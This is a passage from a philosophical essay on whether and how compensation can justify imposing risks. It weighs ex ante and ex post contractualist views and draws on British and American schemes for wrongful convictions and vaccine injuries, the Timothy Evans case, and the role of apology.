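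Frick's test applies to each act when it is performed, which may offer the ex ante view a way out. Once the debris has fallen, the state has to decide whether to help Jeb, and by then his loss is certain. He can object to living with one arm and no support, while each of 100 million passengers can object only to paying half a cent. The dollar he received earlier hardly weakens his objection, because he never agreed to take it in exchange for his claim. Endörfer would probably say that this is the generous duty of aid again. Perhaps it is, but a theory need not be more permissive than its rival if it gives the right answer. The more serious problem is that a neighbour who loses an arm in his own threshing machine could make the same objection. The ex ante view would then justify helping Jeb without explaining why air passengers in particular owe him anything.

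### How payment can justify a risk

The ex post view ties compensation to the injury from the start. Jeb's objection to air travel is that he loses an arm, which is worse than anything a passenger would suffer if nobody could fly. Endörfer uses Robert Nozick's definition of full compensation, which makes a person no worse off than he would have been without the harmful act. If Jeb receives that much, he has no remaining burden to object to. The largest remaining objection comes from people who would lose the benefits of flying if it were banned, so the ex post view permits flying. Endörfer thinks critics who say the view would forbid ordinary life have forgotten that people can compensate those they harm.

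Compensating people does not justify every way of harming them. Endörfer imagines a rule that lets people point a revolver with five bullets in its six chambers at a stranger's legs, pull the trigger once and compensate the stranger for any injury. Both views can forbid this, because people have reasons to reject such treatment that don't depend on how badly off it leaves them. For the same reason, a government could not justify framing Joan by compensating her afterwards. Compensation may also cost so much that the people who would have to pay for it can reject the practice.

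Money can't make up for death, so on the ex post view we have to compare deaths with deaths. Endörfer uses Scanlon's tie-breaker to allow ambulances to speed if they save more people than they kill. But a vaccine that kills ten people in a million to spare the rest three weeks in bed remains forbidden, however much the state pays the families. Endörfer accepts results like this, and suggests that if we can't compensate people, perhaps we should not route planes over their houses or set speed limits that are almost certain to kill someone. His position is consistent, but it will not reassure anyone who rejected the ex post view because it was too strict about deaths.

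Unlike the vaccine, courts can pass the ex post test even if they pay nothing to the innocent people they imprison, because freed criminals do harm comparable to false imprisonment. Joan's claim to compensation rests on a second comparison, between courts that pay and courts that don't. Each taxpayer's objection to paying a penny is trivial compared with Joan's objection to spending four years in prison and having nothing to live on afterwards.

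Alm (2008), in *Contractualism, Reciprocity, Compensation*, is more pessimistic than Endörfer. He argues that no theory of Scanlon's type can adequately account for the duty to compensate, at least not in a way that matches what people actually do.

### What governments pay

In Britain, section 133 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988 requires the government to compensate someone whose conviction a court has reversed because a new fact shows beyond reasonable doubt that there has been a miscarriage of justice. The person does not have to show that an official did anything wrong. People who can show that may also sue, as a minister told Parliament (Parallel Parliament, *Compensation for Miscarriages of Justice (Alteration of Overall Compensation Limits) Order 2025*, 2025).

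Since 2014, however, claimants in England and Wales have had to meet a stricter test. The new fact must show beyond reasonable doubt that they did not commit the offence. Joan would probably pass, thanks to the other woman's confession. She could receive at most £650,000. The limit is £1.3 million for people who spent at least ten years in prison. The government raised both limits by 30 per cent in October 2025. *Miscarriage of Justice application service (MOJAS) claims Management Information* (2026) covers ten years in which the Ministry of Justice received 766 applications and paid out about £2.6 million. Many applicants had no case, and some had never been convicted of anything. But in the last of those years, officials still refused 16 of the 22 applications they assessed in full.

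The scheme used to be more generous. The Justice Gap's *MoJ rejects more than 90% of compensation claims from wrongly convicted* reports payments of more than £81 million to 306 people between 1999 and 2007, and £2.4 million to 35 people between 2016 and 2024. The average payment fell from about £265,000 to about £69,000. Part of the fall may be due to the 2006 abolition of a separate scheme that let ministers pay at their discretion.

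Victor Nealon and Sam Hallam were among those who received no compensation. Nealon had served more than 17 years for attempted rape and Hallam more than seven for murder when new evidence led the appeal court to quash their convictions. They argued that the government had violated their right to be presumed innocent by making them prove their innocence. In *Judgment concerning the United Kingdom* (June 2024), the European Court of Human Rights held that it had not. The vote was 12 to 5, according to the Law Gazette. The majority reasoned that refusing to pay someone because he has not proved his innocence is different from calling him guilty.

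That may be good law, but it doesn't explain why the test should be so strict. The usual reason for demanding near certainty is to avoid imprisoning innocent people, and paying a guilty person by mistake sends nobody to prison. If anything, the worse error here is to leave an innocent person with nothing after years in a cell. In 2025 the Law Commission's *Criminal appeals*, a review of the law in England and Wales, provisionally proposed that claimants should only have to show they were more likely innocent than not.

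American law usually compensates wrongly imprisoned people by the year. Under 28 U.S.C. § 2513, a federal prisoner who proves her innocence can receive up to $50,000 for each year in prison, or $100,000 for each year on death row. She gets nothing if her own misconduct or neglect brought about the prosecution. Most states have similar laws, but the amounts vary. Texas pays $80,000 a year plus an annuity, while North Carolina paid Ronald Cotton about $110,000 for his eleven years. Prisoners whom the police framed can also sue for violations of their rights, and juries sometimes award them many times what these laws provide.

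For vaccines, the United States goes further. Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986, after lawsuits had driven manufacturers out of the market. Petrie-Flom Center's *Liability for COVID-19 Vaccine Harms* (2022) gives this as one of two reasons for keeping such claims out of the ordinary courts. The other is that those courts require proof of fault, and a vaccine can injure someone even when nobody made, tested or injected it carelessly. Under the programme, a claimant doesn't have to prove fault and often doesn't have to prove causation either, because the programme presumes that a vaccine caused certain injuries, listed in an official table, if they appear within a set time. The programme is funded by a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease it prevents. Claims about COVID-19 vaccines have gone to a separate programme, which lawyers criticise as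 much less adequate.

The 1976 influenza programme shows how much the standard of proof matters. The vaccine probably caused about 400 of the 532 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, so there was roughly a 75 per cent chance that it had caused any given patient's illness. If patients had needed proof beyond reasonable doubt, as Nealon did, none of the 400 would have received anything. If they had needed to show only that the vaccine was the more likely cause, all 532 would have qualified, including some 130 who would have fallen ill anyway. In 1978 the government stopped requiring people with the syndrome to prove negligence, and it eventually paid out tens of millions of dollars.

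These schemes all pay people after the harm, as the ex post view requires, rather than giving everybody at risk fifty cents. But limits on payment mean that they often fall short of Nozick's full compensation. The vaccine programme closely fits Cai's principle, since the people who benefit from vaccination pay a small tax to support the few whom it injures. A consequentialist can also defend it as a way to keep vaccines on sale. Lawsuits against dishonest detectives fit the older idea that compensation corrects a wrong. Section 133 is harder to classify because it requires no fault, like Cai's principle, yet excludes most of those whom the courts have probably harmed. It also excludes anyone who wins an ordinary appeal within the time limit, even after months in prison. No theory considered here supports that combination, which looks more like a way to save money.

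### Losses that money does not reach

In 1950 the British state hanged Timothy Evans for murdering his baby daughter. Three years later the police discovered that John Christie, his neighbour and the main witness against him, was a serial killer. The government paid compensation to Evans's sister and half-sister in 2003. Section 133 also provides for payment to a dead person's representatives. Such payments can make up for some of what the relatives suffered, but by Nozick's definition they do nothing to compensate the person who died.

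*Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* concludes from cases like these that compensation can correct an unfair distribution of risk only if the harm is reversible. If it is irreversible, society has a collective responsibility to regulate the risk fairly in advance. This is a reason to avoid executions even if one is unsure whether they deter murder, because a state that does not execute people can still do something for those it convicts by mistake.

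Prison also does irreversible harm. When the British government raised its limits on compensation, the Lord Chancellor, Shabana Mahmood, spoke of "the years they cannot get back", as The Justice Gap reported. Subramanyam Vedam lost more than forty years. But a released prisoner can use money to find a home, train for work or see a doctor, so the difference between prison and execution is still large for most people. The difference shrinks as sentences lengthen and disappears for someone who dies in prison.

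False conviction also differs from falling debris in a way that weakens Endörfer's solution. Everyone can see that Jeb has lost an arm, but most innocent prisoners look like guilty ones and can't claim compensation until someone discovers the mistake. If Gross and colleagues' estimate is right, at least 180 innocent people whom American courts had sentenced to death had no prospect of compensation at the end of 2004, however generous the law was. A legislator who follows the ex post view therefore can't justify courts by promising to pay the victims, because she knows that most of them will not be paid. She has to justify courts by the crime they prevent. She also has a reason to spend money looking for mistakes before she raises the limit on payments.

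### Apology and correction

The state could send Joan a cheque for £400,000 with a letter saying that it regrets what it did to her, or with a form asking for her bank details. *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks* (Hayenhjelm 2019) calls the first apologetic compensation and the second non-apologetic compensation, which only restores what a person has lost. Many philosophers think that money cannot repair a moral injury unless punishment or an apology accompanies it. Hayenhjelm argues that the payment can itself be the apology, and that this is enough to repair the injury.

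She is writing about wrongful acts, and it is less clear what the state should apologise for when everyone acted well. The judge may feel agent-regret, but Joan's claim can't depend on his temperament. The state can always withdraw its condemnation of Joan as publicly as it made it. Dworkin's distinction explains why money is not a substitute. Money can relieve the bare harm of lost earnings and lost years, but the moral harm lies partly in the false condemnation, which would continue if the state paid her quietly without withdrawing it.

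In practice the two are hard to separate. Before the 2014 change, a British support service for exonerated people called compensation "the closest they will come to receiving an apology from the State", in a statement that The Justice Gap quoted. If compensation serves as an apology, refusing to pay it also sends a message. The judges in Strasbourg may be right that the refusal did not declare Nealon guilty, but an employer who read about it could easily conclude that it did.

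An official body can also owe an ordinary apology, one that admits fault, for its own failures. Andrew Malkinson spent 17 years in prison for a rape he did not commit. The Criminal Cases Review Commission twice declined to send his case back to the appeal court before the court cleared him in 2023. The commission apologised to him in April 2024 and admitted fault. If it had handled his case well and still missed the truth, it could have expressed regret and corrected the record, but an admission of fault would have been false.

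Correcting a wrongful conviction can be worthwhile even when it comes too late to comfort anyone. The government pardoned Evans in 1966, sixteen years after his death. His half-sister later went to court to have the conviction quashed, because a pardon leaves it formally in place. In 2004 the High Court accepted that Evans had murdered neither his wife nor his child, but refused her request, partly because another appeal would cost too much. If moral harm doesn't depend on what a person feels, as Dworkin thinks, Evans still had something to gain from that appeal.
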